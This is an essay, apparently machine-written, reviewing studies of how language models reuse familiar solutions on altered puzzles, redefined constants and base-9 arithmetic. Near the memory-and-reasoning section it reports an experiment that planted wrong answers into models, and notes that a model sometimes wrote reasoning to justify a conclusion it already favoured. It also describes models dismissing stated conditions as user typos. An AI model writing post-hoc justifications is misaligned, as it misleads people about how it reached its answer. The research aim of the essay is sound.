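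The hardest questions can also be read another way. The Earth's surface area is 4πr², or about 510 million square kilometres. If π is 500, the formula gives about 81 billion. But using the name π for a different number doesn't make the planet larger, so someone could reasonably answer 510 million. The same goes for the diagonal of a square when a question redefines the square root of 2. A more knowledgeable model may be more likely to recognise that the real quantity stays the same.

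Stringli and colleagues didn't test people on these questions. They cite the perfect human agreement on the prize task, but its questions were much simpler. For the hardest questions in their own set, we don't know how many people would calculate an area of 81 billion square kilometres and how many would object.

The format of the question made a large difference. Llama 405B chose the old answer for 14 of the 15 hardest questions when it was listed among several choices, but gave it for only 8 when writing freely. Worked examples reduced anchoring more than step-by-step prompts did, which would make sense if the anchoring came partly from uncertainty about what the questioner wanted.

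Among newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet anchored on 6 of the hardest questions, compared with 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its extended reasoning made little further difference. The old values may be hard to suppress even with time to think, or the model may read the question as being about the real Earth, in which case more thinking would not change its answer.

### A string, a fact or a procedure

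The wrong answers in these tests come from reusing three different kinds of memory.

| What the model reuses | Example | Wrong answer that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| A string of words | "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" | "fonder" instead of "heavy" |
| A fact | π is about 3.14 | 3 as the first digit of a π redefined as 462 |
| A procedure | Carry when a column reaches ten | 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9 |

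A model can recite a proverb by continuing a familiar sequence of words, without applying a method. The memo trap therefore shows that strong memories can override an instruction, but it is weak evidence about whether models apply procedures rigidly.

Redefinition tasks test whether a model reuses remembered facts. If π is redefined and a model still calculates the Earth's area with the usual value, it has followed the right steps, 4 × π × r², with the wrong number. If it just remembers the area, it hasn't followed a procedure. Most tests with false premises also test the reuse of facts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary questions, but only 41.2% and 36.0% when the premises contradicted known facts. It concludes that the models were reciting what they knew instead of reasoning from the premises. The test changed only the facts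 and kept the usual rules of inference.

Arithmetic in another base gives the most direct evidence about procedures, because the steps themselves have to change. Lists that start at position 1 are similar, since every step that looks up an item must shift by one. The chess task involves both procedures and facts. The pieces move in the usual way, but the facts about where they start have changed, and a model may also remember common openings as strings of moves.

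Even addition doesn't always require a procedure. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10, so a model could have memorised many of the sums. Wu and colleagues see a sign of memorisation in GPT-4's scores on longer sums. When the numbers went from two digits to four, its score fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that difficulty should have little effect on a model's accuracy when it has memorised the answers.

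But a model that makes fewer errors per column in base 10 would show much the same pattern. If GPT-4 had a fixed chance of getting each column right in base 9, its score of 38.6% on two columns would imply about 15% on four (0.386²), almost exactly what it scored. The slow decline in base 10 could therefore come from a well-practised procedure as easily as from memorised sums.

### Are changed rules just less practised?

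People would also do worse at addition in base 9, at least at first, because they have added in base 10 since childhood and may never have used another base. If models do worse for the same reason, their lower scores show only that practice helps.

Wu and colleagues reply that people might be slower under a changed rule but could answer correctly with enough time, and that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. They had no human participants, so their claim about people is a hypothesis. Their claim about an ideal learner describes what a good reasoner should be able to do, but doesn't explain why a model falls short.

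Their own results suggest that practice matters a lot. GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9 (60.2% against 38.6%), although base 9 is closer to base 10. Both use only ordinary digits, so both should cue base-10 arithmetic about equally. The gap probably arises because base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is rare.

*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) offers a comparison in which the symbols change but the rules don't. It tested models on ordinary arithmetic written in numerals from less familiar scripts. Of the prompt changes tried, a list matching each unfamiliar digit to its usual equivalent helped most. Carrying still happens at ten in these problems, so the errors can't come from applying the usual procedure. Unfamiliarity can evidently cause errors even when the rules stay the same.

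The objection therefore holds against a simple comparison of scores. A solver may do badly in base 9 for lack of practice, whereas in an Einstellung effect, practice in base 10 does the harm. Practice in base 10 probably helps overall, because a solver who had never learned to carry at ten would find it harder to learn to carry at nine. Any harm should show up at particular steps, such as a column that adds up to exactly nine, where the base-10 procedure writes a 9 and the base-9 procedure carries.

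Researchers could look for that harm by counting how many wrong answers in base 9 match the base-10 sum and comparing that count with the number expected from random slips. They could also train two small models on the same modest number of base-9 sums and give one of them a lot of base-10 practice as well. If the model with base-10 practice wrote 9 more often than the other in columns that add up to nine, that practice would be the cause.

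The objection mostly doesn't apply to the memo trap, since ending a phrase with "heavy" takes no practice and the word is already in the prompt. But the memo trap doesn't involve a procedure. An altered puzzle such as the farmer's boat with three compartments has the advantage that its familiar solution is a procedure, and its new solution, a single crossing, also takes no practice.

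## How the old procedure takes over a model's reasoning

In its written reasoning, a model sometimes notes a changed condition and then works its way back to the old solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers. In the original, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. If no rabbits die, the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs never changes.

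A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model considered the same reading but dismissed it as trivial. It then took the rabbits to be *temporarily* infertile, as young rabbits are in the original problem, and applied the usual Fibonacci growth.

The growth calculation would have been right for the original puzzle. The model made its mistake earlier, when it replaced a condition it had already read. A model made a similar mistake on an altered version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The altered version said that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated that statement as a typo.

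### The problems in ReasoningTrap

Jang and colleagues' collection, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school students, and MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. A second model and a human checker then removed versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left 84 of the 1,100.

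The puzzles are altered to make their answers trivial. In one, the solver must measure 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons. In another, the solver is told that one of twelve coins is rumoured to be heavier, then that all the coins are identical, and must say which is heavier. The 80 puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a model that gets stuck on one idea can get several puzzles wrong.

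The mathematics problems are less reliable. Three of the six that the paper prints have faulty official answers. For example, one asks for every real number x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and gives the answers 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value when 1/84 is possible, and the third asks for a least value that doesn't exist. Six problems are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. They matter because a model that carefully rejects x = −1 loses the mark, while a hasty one gets it. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence about extended reasoning.

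### Measuring how much of the old solution appears

To measure how far a response follows the original solution, Jang and colleagues split it into paragraphs. They turned each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether it was more similar to the original solution or to the correct solution of the altered problem. The contamination ratio is

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

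If a response has ten paragraphs and six are closer to the original solution, its ratio is 0.6.

Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell steeply. So a model can apparently bring up the old solution and still recover. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the contamination grew as the response went on. Models without long reasoning showed no such consistent pattern.

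This fits the rabbit example, but the ratio is a crude measure. A paragraph that explains why the Fibonacci solution *doesn't* apply may well resemble that solution, so it could count as contaminated. The ratio also can't show whether the old material caused the wrong answer or appeared because the model was already going to give that answer.

### Separating misreading from misapplying

A model might give the old answer because it missed the change. Jang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, which counts only the attempts where the model seemed to have understood the conditions:

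perception-adjusted score = correct attempts with the conditions understood / all attempts with the conditions understood

Suppose a model makes ten attempts and seems to understand the conditions in six. It gets three of those six right, and one of the other four. Its ordinary accuracy is 40%, but its perception-adjusted score is 3/6, or 50%.

GPT-4o-mini used the first 15 paragraphs of each response to judge whether the model had understood the question. But its instructions were to check whether part of the response resembled the official solution. A response therefore passed if it had started with roughly the right approach, which takes more than understanding the question.

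The judge saw only the first fifteen paragraphs of each response, which probably favours models that write short answers. If those paragraphs are the whole answer, a wrong answer is less likely to resemble the official solution, and the score leaves out wrong answers that don't resemble it. A longer response that started well and went wrong after the fifteenth paragraph still counted as a failure.

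The adjustment can also be very large. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 29.5% of the puzzles, but its adjusted score was 56.4% because the judge rated it as having understood the conditions in only 40% of attempts. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning, so the judge presumably received little of it. Ordinary accuracy is safer for comparing models.

### Three ways back to the original problem

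Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns. In the first, which they call interpretation overload, the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain condition and switching between them, as when it changes "permanently" infertile to "temporarily" infertile.

The second is input distrust, where the model treats the unusual condition as a user error, such as a typo or mistranslation, as with the Tower of Hanoi. The third is partial instruction attention, where the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

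Distrusting the input is sometimes reasonable, since people do misquote puzzles, and a helpful answer might point out the likely mistake. But a sentence saying that a puzzle is *not* the Tower of Hanoi is hard to explain as a typo. A careful solver could also answer the question as written and mention the doubt.

### Results with and without extended reasoning

The table shows scores on the puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. The Qwen3, Claude and Gemini rows each compare a single model with extended reasoning off and on. In the other two rows, developers trained the second model from the first or from a closely related model.

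| Model | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: on | Adjusted: off | Adjusted: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 40.9% | 39.1% |

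Qwen3-32B lost about 30 points when it reasoned at length, although the judge found that it understood the conditions more often (96% of attempts, up from 84%). A difference in general ability can't explain the drop, because the comparison is within one model. The model could evidently solve many of these puzzles when it reasoned only briefly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way, so extended reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this failure. QwQ-32B was more accurate than the model it came from, but its adjusted score was no higher. The judge marked QwQ as understanding the conditions in 98% of attempts, compared with 73% for the earlier model, so its gain in accuracy may come from reading the conditions better.

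ReasoningTrap doesn't test the same easy logic in unfamiliar wording, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from recognising a famous puzzle. In Malek and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse on altered puzzles than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the gap was at least as large when the puzzles had new settings. The reasoning version therefore seems to have had trouble with easy puzzles in general, and some of Qwen3's failures could have the same cause.

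### Cutting the reasoning short

If a longer chain of reasoning gives the old solution more chances to take over, stopping the chain early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this by making Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer after a set number of tokens (words or parts of words). The limits ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens for AIME and from 2,000 to 6,000 for MATH500.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
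|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| High | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| None | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |

Shorter reasoning improved performance on the altered problems but worsened it on the originals. If most problems are ordinary, limiting the reasoning on all of them would therefore lower overall performance. Limiting it only on altered problems requires identifying them first, and a model that could do that reliably might not need the limit.

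The faulty answer key may account for part of the improvement, since a model with less time is less likely to find that x = −1 doesn't work. The pattern also didn't hold for o4-mini, whose accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at the highest.

The researchers also tried using three prompt hints to tell Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32% and 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems. Scores on the original problems changed by no more than 3 points.

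The best hint brought the model nearly back to the 43.4% it scored on AIME without extended reasoning. But it still failed more than half of the altered problems, and assumptions about typos can't explain those failures unless the model ignored the hint.

### Older problems with a new principle

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined directly whether wrong answers reused the original method. They altered problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, the number of people infected by a virus doubles every day, the whole city is infected after 6 days, and the question is when half the city was infected. The tempting answer is 3 days, but the right one is 5, because the number doubles on the last day.

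In their main experiment, they kept most of the wording and changed the mathematics behind it:

- Questions about the total price of two items became questions about walking to two places along a partly shared route. Adding the two distances counts the shared part twice.
- Questions about people working together became questions about people walking together, where the number of people makes no difference to the distance.
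- Questions about numbers that double became questions about numbers that rise by the same amount each day.

On the first kind, five models of the time averaged 99.1% on the originals and 1.5% on the altered problems. Applying the original method, which here meant adding the distances, accounted for 95.9% of their errors. For the other two kinds, it accounted for only 52.8% and 51.4%.

Ma and colleagues compare the models' answers to human intuition, but the growth problems suggest that the models reuse a correction to that intuition. If the infections start from zero and rise by the same amount each day, half the city is infected after 3 days. This is also the tempting wrong answer to the original problem, so a naive solver would get the altered version right. A model that answers 5 has applied the correction that only the original requires.

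OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was also tested on the problems. Changing only the numbers hardly affected its performance, but when the principle changed, its accuracy averaged 10%. It reused the original method in all of its errors on the first kind of problem, and in 68% and 76% of its errors on the other two kinds. The model was therefore much better at applying a known method to new numbers than at detecting when the method no longer applied.

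The human comparison is weak. Five researchers from the same laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems, so only one person attempted each problem. These models are also long out of date.

### A famous paradox with a trivial question

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which tested models from mid-2025, uses a more extreme version of the same idea. In one question, models are told that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and are then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The first part comes from the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a shared birthday.

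The models often began their reasoning by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox or another famous problem, then tried to apply that problem's complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when they were allowed to reason for longer.

Adding irrelevant mathematical sentences to these questions tended to raise accuracy, especially for OpenAI's o3, probably because the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise. Irrelevant material normally makes a question harder, and it did for several models when the same kind of counting question had no famous framing. The difference is good evidence that recognising the paradox caused some of the errors.

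Even so, a person might wonder whether the question about rooms was a mistake, since nobody would normally state those facts and then ask that, and more reasoning could strengthen this suspicion. The plain counting questions don't raise it. One begins with an apple and an orange, adds some unrelated probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on such questions without extended reasoning, but only about 85–90% accurate when it reasoned at length. Since these questions have no famous solution, the drop looks like distraction. A drop in accuracy with longer reasoning therefore isn't enough to show an Einstellung effect.

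Longer reasoning did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Increasing model size and lengthening reasoning can cause failures on different tasks, because a larger model has stronger memories from training, while longer reasoning gives the same model more chances to use its memories or correct them.

### How common the old answer is

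One explanation for all these errors is that the old answer is much more common in the training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted that models trained on next-word prediction would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks with a fixed rule, where probability shouldn't matter.

The effect appears when GPT-4 decodes a simple cipher, which requires moving every letter the same number of places in the alphabet, whatever the message is. It decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

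McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did much better on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also did worse on rare versions than on common ones when the problems were more difficult, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

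A calculation with invented numbers shows how a common puzzle could outweigh a clearly stated change. Suppose that 99% of texts that open like the rabbit puzzle are the original, and 1% are a version with infertile rabbits. Suppose also that one copy of the original in a thousand contains the words "permanently infertile" by mistake. After reading those words, the chance that the text is really the original is

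(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 9%

If the original instead makes up 99.99% of such texts, the same calculation gives 91%. A good predictor would then treat the condition as a mistake, which Jang and colleagues call input distrust. This also fits the finding that models were more likely to fail an altered riddle if they had memorised the original.

Frequency alone doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B did worse with extended reasoning, because it had the same training in both modes. McCoy and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Each step of a reasoning chain is also generated text, so each step may lean toward what is common. If a model had a 1% chance of switching to the old solution at every step and never corrected itself, it would switch in about 39% of 50-step chains (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice, models can also correct themselves, so whether a longer chain helps depends on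 whether they switch to the old solution more often than they recover from it.

### Cues in the wording

Another explanation is that particular words trigger a response, and the rest of the problem has too little influence to stop it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured this with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. The car has to be there, so the person has to drive, but six of the seven open models tested preferred walking.

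The researchers varied the distance to the car wash and recorded the log-odds of walking over driving, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Needing the car lowered the log-odds by a roughly constant amount at every distance but didn't rule out walking. The failing models switched to driving only once the distance reached a threshold, which was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

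Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short distance adds 8 to the log-odds of walking and needing the car subtracts 5. The total is 3, or a 95% probability of walking. Needing the car lowers that probability, but the short distance outweighs it. Similarly, a model could take the rabbits' infertility into account and still favor Fibonacci growth.

The car-wash experiment supports the idea of competing cues, but it measured immediate preferences between two answers, so it doesn't show what happens over a long chain of reasoning. The car-wash question also isn't an altered version of a famous problem.

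A cue can also come from the model's own words. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied a model before the later stages of its training. Inserting "Okay" at the start of a paragraph made the model's internal activity more like its activity on written-out reasoning in the training documents. Starting with "Problem" instead made the activity more like that on text *about* reasoning, and the model got only 6.3% of answers right. In one case it listed the steps but never did the calculation. If one word can do this, a sentence such as "this resembles the birthday paradox" may well make the model more likely to produce the paradox's solution.

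The frequency and cue explanations are compatible. Training on common text would create the association, and a cue in the problem or the reasoning would trigger it. The cue explanation is easier to test because an experimenter can remove the cue or hide it, as the irrelevant sentences did for o3.

### Does rewarding correct answers make it worse?

Developers usually train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. A model can earn the reward by recognising a known problem and repeating its solution, and if the training problems are never altered, nothing teaches it to check for changes. Children do get such practice, and in a study that Fascendini and colleagues review, those aged three to seven gradually learned to tell riddles that need an inventive answer from literal questions.

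Jang and colleagues suspect that reward training makes models more rigid, but their evidence is mixed. They tested five models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with different kinds of rewards. All five had lower adjusted scores than the original model on the altered AIME problems, but two had higher ordinary accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems. They did not identify which part of the training might be responsible.

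In one unusual case, reward training clearly brought out stored answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math that had improved on standard tests even though its training rewarded incorrect answers. The model had apparently seen the test problems before, and the training made it more likely to recall their answers. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorised the tests, didn't respond this way.

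Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, found the opposite with ordinary rewards. They first trained models to associate certain multiple-choice questions with wrong answers, then checked how often the models gave the planted answers after reasoning. Reward training on mathematics and logic questions lowered this rate from 38% to 26% for one 8-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9%. Models that had learned to reason by copying another model's answers were more likely to give the planted answers than reward-trained models were.

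Reward training may strengthen whatever process already produces a model's correct answers, which would be recall if the model has memorised the test and reasoning if it hasn't. This would explain both results and would mean that the choice of training problems matters more than the use of rewards. However, neither study tested altered versions of famous problems.

### Memory and reasoning inside the model

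Wang and colleagues also looked for where memory and reasoning compete inside a model. They used patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They focused on attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and chose the 5% whose activity best predicted whether the model would give the planted answer.

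Replacing those heads' activity with activity from the model before it had learned the wrong answers restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with only 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying activity from the altered model into the original produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time. These interventions show that the chosen heads affect which answer the model gives, which a correlation alone could not show.

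The researchers then stopped the reasoning after each step and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. When the model's final answer came from reasoning, it had favoured the planted answer strongly at first and then less so, but when the final answer came from memory, the planted answer was ahead throughout. In some cases the model also wrote reasoning that led to the planted answer, apparently to justify a conclusion it already favoured.

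This raises a doubt about the rabbit example, where the model seems to start well and then go wrong. The model could already favor the Fibonacci answer while it is still writing about infertile rabbits. The rising contamination in ReasoningTrap would then show when the old solution appears in the text, which may be later than when the model starts to favor it. Measuring which answer the model prefers after each step of the rabbit puzzle would show when that preference begins.

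Yan and colleagues studied a different model and found that a different part of it was involved in recalling memorised answers. When they restored three middle layers (stages of processing) to their state before the reward training, accuracy on the recalled MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on other problems barely changed. The model still got most of the recalled problems right, so those layers can't be the only part involved.

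Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that the balance between reasoning and recall depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that researchers can strengthen or weaken. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from recall questions, but examines whether further training changes that direction. If it does, a detector built for one version of a model could fail on the next.

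These results support the general idea that a stored answer can compete with a reasoned one, but none of the experiments followed a well-known procedure as it took over a model's reasoning on an altered puzzle. A planted letter such as "B" has no steps, so the mechanism that retrieves it may differ from the one that retrieves a sequence of seven river crossings.

### Does longer reasoning help or harm now?

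In 2025, the effect of extended reasoning on altered puzzles still depended on the model. It badly hurt Qwen3-32B's performance and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, did best in two other tests of altered puzzles that year.

A larger test shows that extended reasoning still doesn't protect models from a related problem, which is that irrelevant text makes them less accurate. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. Models that reasoned by default were more accurate overall, but they still lost 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode. That difference could easily be due to chance.

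Reasoning did affect the kind of error. With the passage added, models without a reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer each time, while reasoning models changed their answers more often. But the passage didn't change the correct answer or method, so the test measured distraction, and unstable answers on it are little evidence of how strongly a model tends to reuse an old solution.

The other recent evidence is more favourable to reasoning. Reasoning usually helped the 2026 models that Avena and colleagues tested on counterintuitive probability questions, and the leading models of late 2026 correctly answer nearly all the simple questions in Google DeepMind's exam. Extended reasoning therefore probably helps the best current models more often than it harms them, even on altered puzzles. This is an inference, because neither test runs the same model with and without reasoning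 on both a famous puzzle and its altered version.

Such a comparison would also need a version of the altered puzzle in unfamiliar wording. If longer reasoning lowered accuracy only when the wording was familiar, the old solution would be the likely cause. If it lowered accuracy in both versions, the model would more likely be overcomplicating easy questions, as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking seems to have done.

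## When a wrong answer shows procedural rigidity

Procedural rigidity means carrying out a familiar procedure where it no longer serves the goal, although the solver could do what the goal requires. A model that takes the goat across first in the boat with three compartments may be showing this. But a model that overlooked the compartments would give the same answer, and so might one that can't plan crossings at all. To conclude that an answer shows procedural rigidity, we need four premises:

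1. The solver can do what the altered problem requires.
2. It registered the change.
3. It carried out the old procedure anyway.
4. Removing the familiar cue restores success.

| Premise | Evidence needed | Studies that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success on a matched problem, preferably over many attempts | Luchins's unpractised group; the altered puzzles that Malek and colleagues moved to new settings |
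| 2 | The solver restates the changed condition or answers a separate question about it | The comprehension checks for base 9; ReasoningTrap's perception-adjusted score |
| 3 | A wrong answer that the old procedure would produce, specified in advance | The riddle study, where most errors came from looking for a missing trick |
| 4 | More success on the matched problem than on the familiar-looking one | The chess positions that differ by one bishop; EARTH and THREA |

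The same matched problem can test both the first and fourth premises, but each premise requires a different result. Suppose a model solves the altered puzzle and the matched one in 6 of 10 attempts each. It can solve the problem, though not reliably, and the familiar wording did no harm. If it solves the matched puzzle in all 10 attempts and the altered one in only 2, both premises hold.

The second premise separates rigidity from misreading. Someone who recognises a puzzle may skim it and miss the new detail. That would still be an Einstellung effect, because earlier experience caused the error, but the solver would be using a procedure that suits the problem they think they have read. A solver can register the change without seeing what follows from it. Students who miss the short jar method have still registered the change, because they have read all three numbers.

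*MedEinst* sorts the diagnostic errors of reasoning models in a similar way. Some models miss the key evidence, some reason too little, and some rationalise their initial diagnosis. The last group fits the second premise best, provided the model mentions the evidence it explains away.

No study described so far establishes all four premises for one model on one famous puzzle. The agent test comes closest, since DeepSeek received the failure messages, kept returning to the old tools, and found the new ones once it was told to switch.

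### Did the model assume a typing error?

People often misquote puzzles. If a user who writes about infertile rabbits probably meant the Fibonacci problem, the Fibonacci answer is the helpful one. A model that reasons this way could satisfy all four premises: it can solve the altered puzzle, it noticed the change, it used the old procedure, and it would succeed in unfamiliar wording, where there is no famous original for the user to have misquoted. But it wouldn't be rigid, because the procedure serves the goal it thinks the user has.

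The four premises therefore need an extra check. If a model suspects a typo, we would expect it to fail mostly where a typo is plausible, and to recover when the user confirms the wording. A typo is plausible when 13 chameleons become 15, but implausible when the altered problem includes the phrase "three secure, separate compartments". Jang and colleagues found that confirming the wording prevented only some of Qwen3-32B's errors.

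### Is the altered question unclear?

Someone who edits a puzzle knows the intended answer and can easily miss other readings. Some questions in earlier sections can be read in more than one way, such as the one about the Earth's surface area when π is 500, or the number game in which the user never mentioned factorials. A model that answers these questions correctly under an unintended reading hasn't made a mistake.

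The best way to check that a question has a clear right answer is to ask people before testing any model. *The Model Says Walk* did this for a set of everyday choices. Five trained raters judged every version of 141 candidate scenarios, and 100 scenarios met the conditions for inclusion, one of which was that at least four raters agreed on the right action. Collections made without this step may well contain many doubtful questions.

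Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the altered riddles, because most people answered them correctly. It also doesn't predict that a model will do worse on the riddles it has memorised.

### Could the model have solved it at all?

Success on a famous puzzle is poor evidence of skill. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) replaced the words in two well-known grid puzzles but kept the logic. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. GPT-4o filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly, but when all five categories of items were replaced, it did about as well as random placement, which gets 20% of the cells right. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy held with two categories replaced but fell when more were replaced.

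These are older models, but the objection is a good one. If a model has only memorised a solution, it may fail on an altered version because it never had a method for such problems, rather than because it failed to use a better one.

Researchers can answer this objection by testing the skill on the altered problem and making that problem easy. The farmer puzzle with three compartments needs only one crossing, while a five-by-five grid takes a long chain of deductions. Malek and colleagues did both, and the models they tested did better when the wording was unfamiliar, but the objection may still hold for the remaining failures.

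### When the old answer doesn't come back

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) looked for a preference for the old answer and didn't find one. In this November study, they removed clues from 48 published grid puzzles, each with a single solution, until two, three or four solutions fitted. In one three-house puzzle, removing a clue meant that either Eric or Peter could be the one who loves soccer. The original solution always remained correct, so a model with a mental set for the original puzzle should have given it unusually often.

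Hou and Tang needed a forecast to define "unusually often", so they fitted a mixture of simple search procedures and random choice to each model's earlier answers. They then shuffled the order of the clues and of the listed values, and compared the models' answers with the forecast.

| Model | Share giving the original solution, minus forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.5 points | −4.6 to 5.7 |
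| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.1 points | −6.3 to 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.6 points | −4.6 to 5.7 |

On the puzzles with four solutions, a model's most common answer made up 65–78% of its valid answers, compared with about 35% if it had chosen evenly. Different models often had the same most common answer. Taken alone, this might suggest that they had all memorised it.

But the solutions the models favoured depended on how the puzzle was presented. When the order of the listed values was reversed, the share of answers giving the solution that a search in the new order would reach first rose by 33 to 41 percentage points. A memorised answer should not change with the order of the values. The models could usually produce the other solutions too, since they found the intended one 77–100% of the time when an added clue singled it out.

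This limits the general claim about altered problems in two ways. Removing part of a published problem doesn't necessarily lead a model to give the published answer, and a model that keeps giving one answer may be following a general search habit. Such a habit resembles a mental set, but it does no harm here because every solution is correct. An experimenter who attributes the answer to memory therefore needs separate evidence of memorisation, such as the model's ability to continue the riddle word for word.

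The result doesn't show that models are free of such sets. Hou and Tang don't know whether these puzzles were in the three models' training data, and a model that wasn't trained on them would have no old answer to repeat. Even if the puzzles were in the data, a model is much less likely to have memorized one grid puzzle among many similar ones than the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The intervals are also consistent with a preference of about five points for the old answer.

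### Isn't it sensible to trust a cue that usually works?

Most texts that begin like the farmer puzzle are the farmer puzzle, so a solver who trusts that resemblance will usually be right. Few problems have been changed, so checking every one for changes would usually waste time and effort. On this view, trusting the resemblance is a good policy even though it occasionally fails.

That is a good defence of having the habit, but it is incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to walk or drive 50 metres, and walking is right for 990 of them. The other ten need to take their car somewhere. A rule of walking short distances is right 99% of the time but wrong for all ten of those people. A solver who also considers the purpose of the trip, which the question states, can get all 1,000 right.

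A sound statistical judgment uses all the available evidence, including the purpose of a trip. People usually walk short distances, but not when they are taking a car to be washed. Ignoring the purpose could make sense for someone with only a second to answer, but it makes less sense for a model that has already processed the words. The objection therefore shows that a solver may do well overall and still be rigid in a particular case.

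### The car-wash question

The question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash comes from a Mastodon user, who asked four chatbots in February 2026 and gave the distance as 50 metres. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Walking short distances is a sound rule of thumb, but it fails here because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

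In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a service that gives access to many models. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" all ten times, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two choices, 71.5% chose "drive".

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people online called the question unclear. The 28.5% of people who chose walking slightly support that complaint, though they may have answered too fast. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, said the failing models were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. This suggests that their wrong answers came more from haste than from a reasonable second reading of the question.

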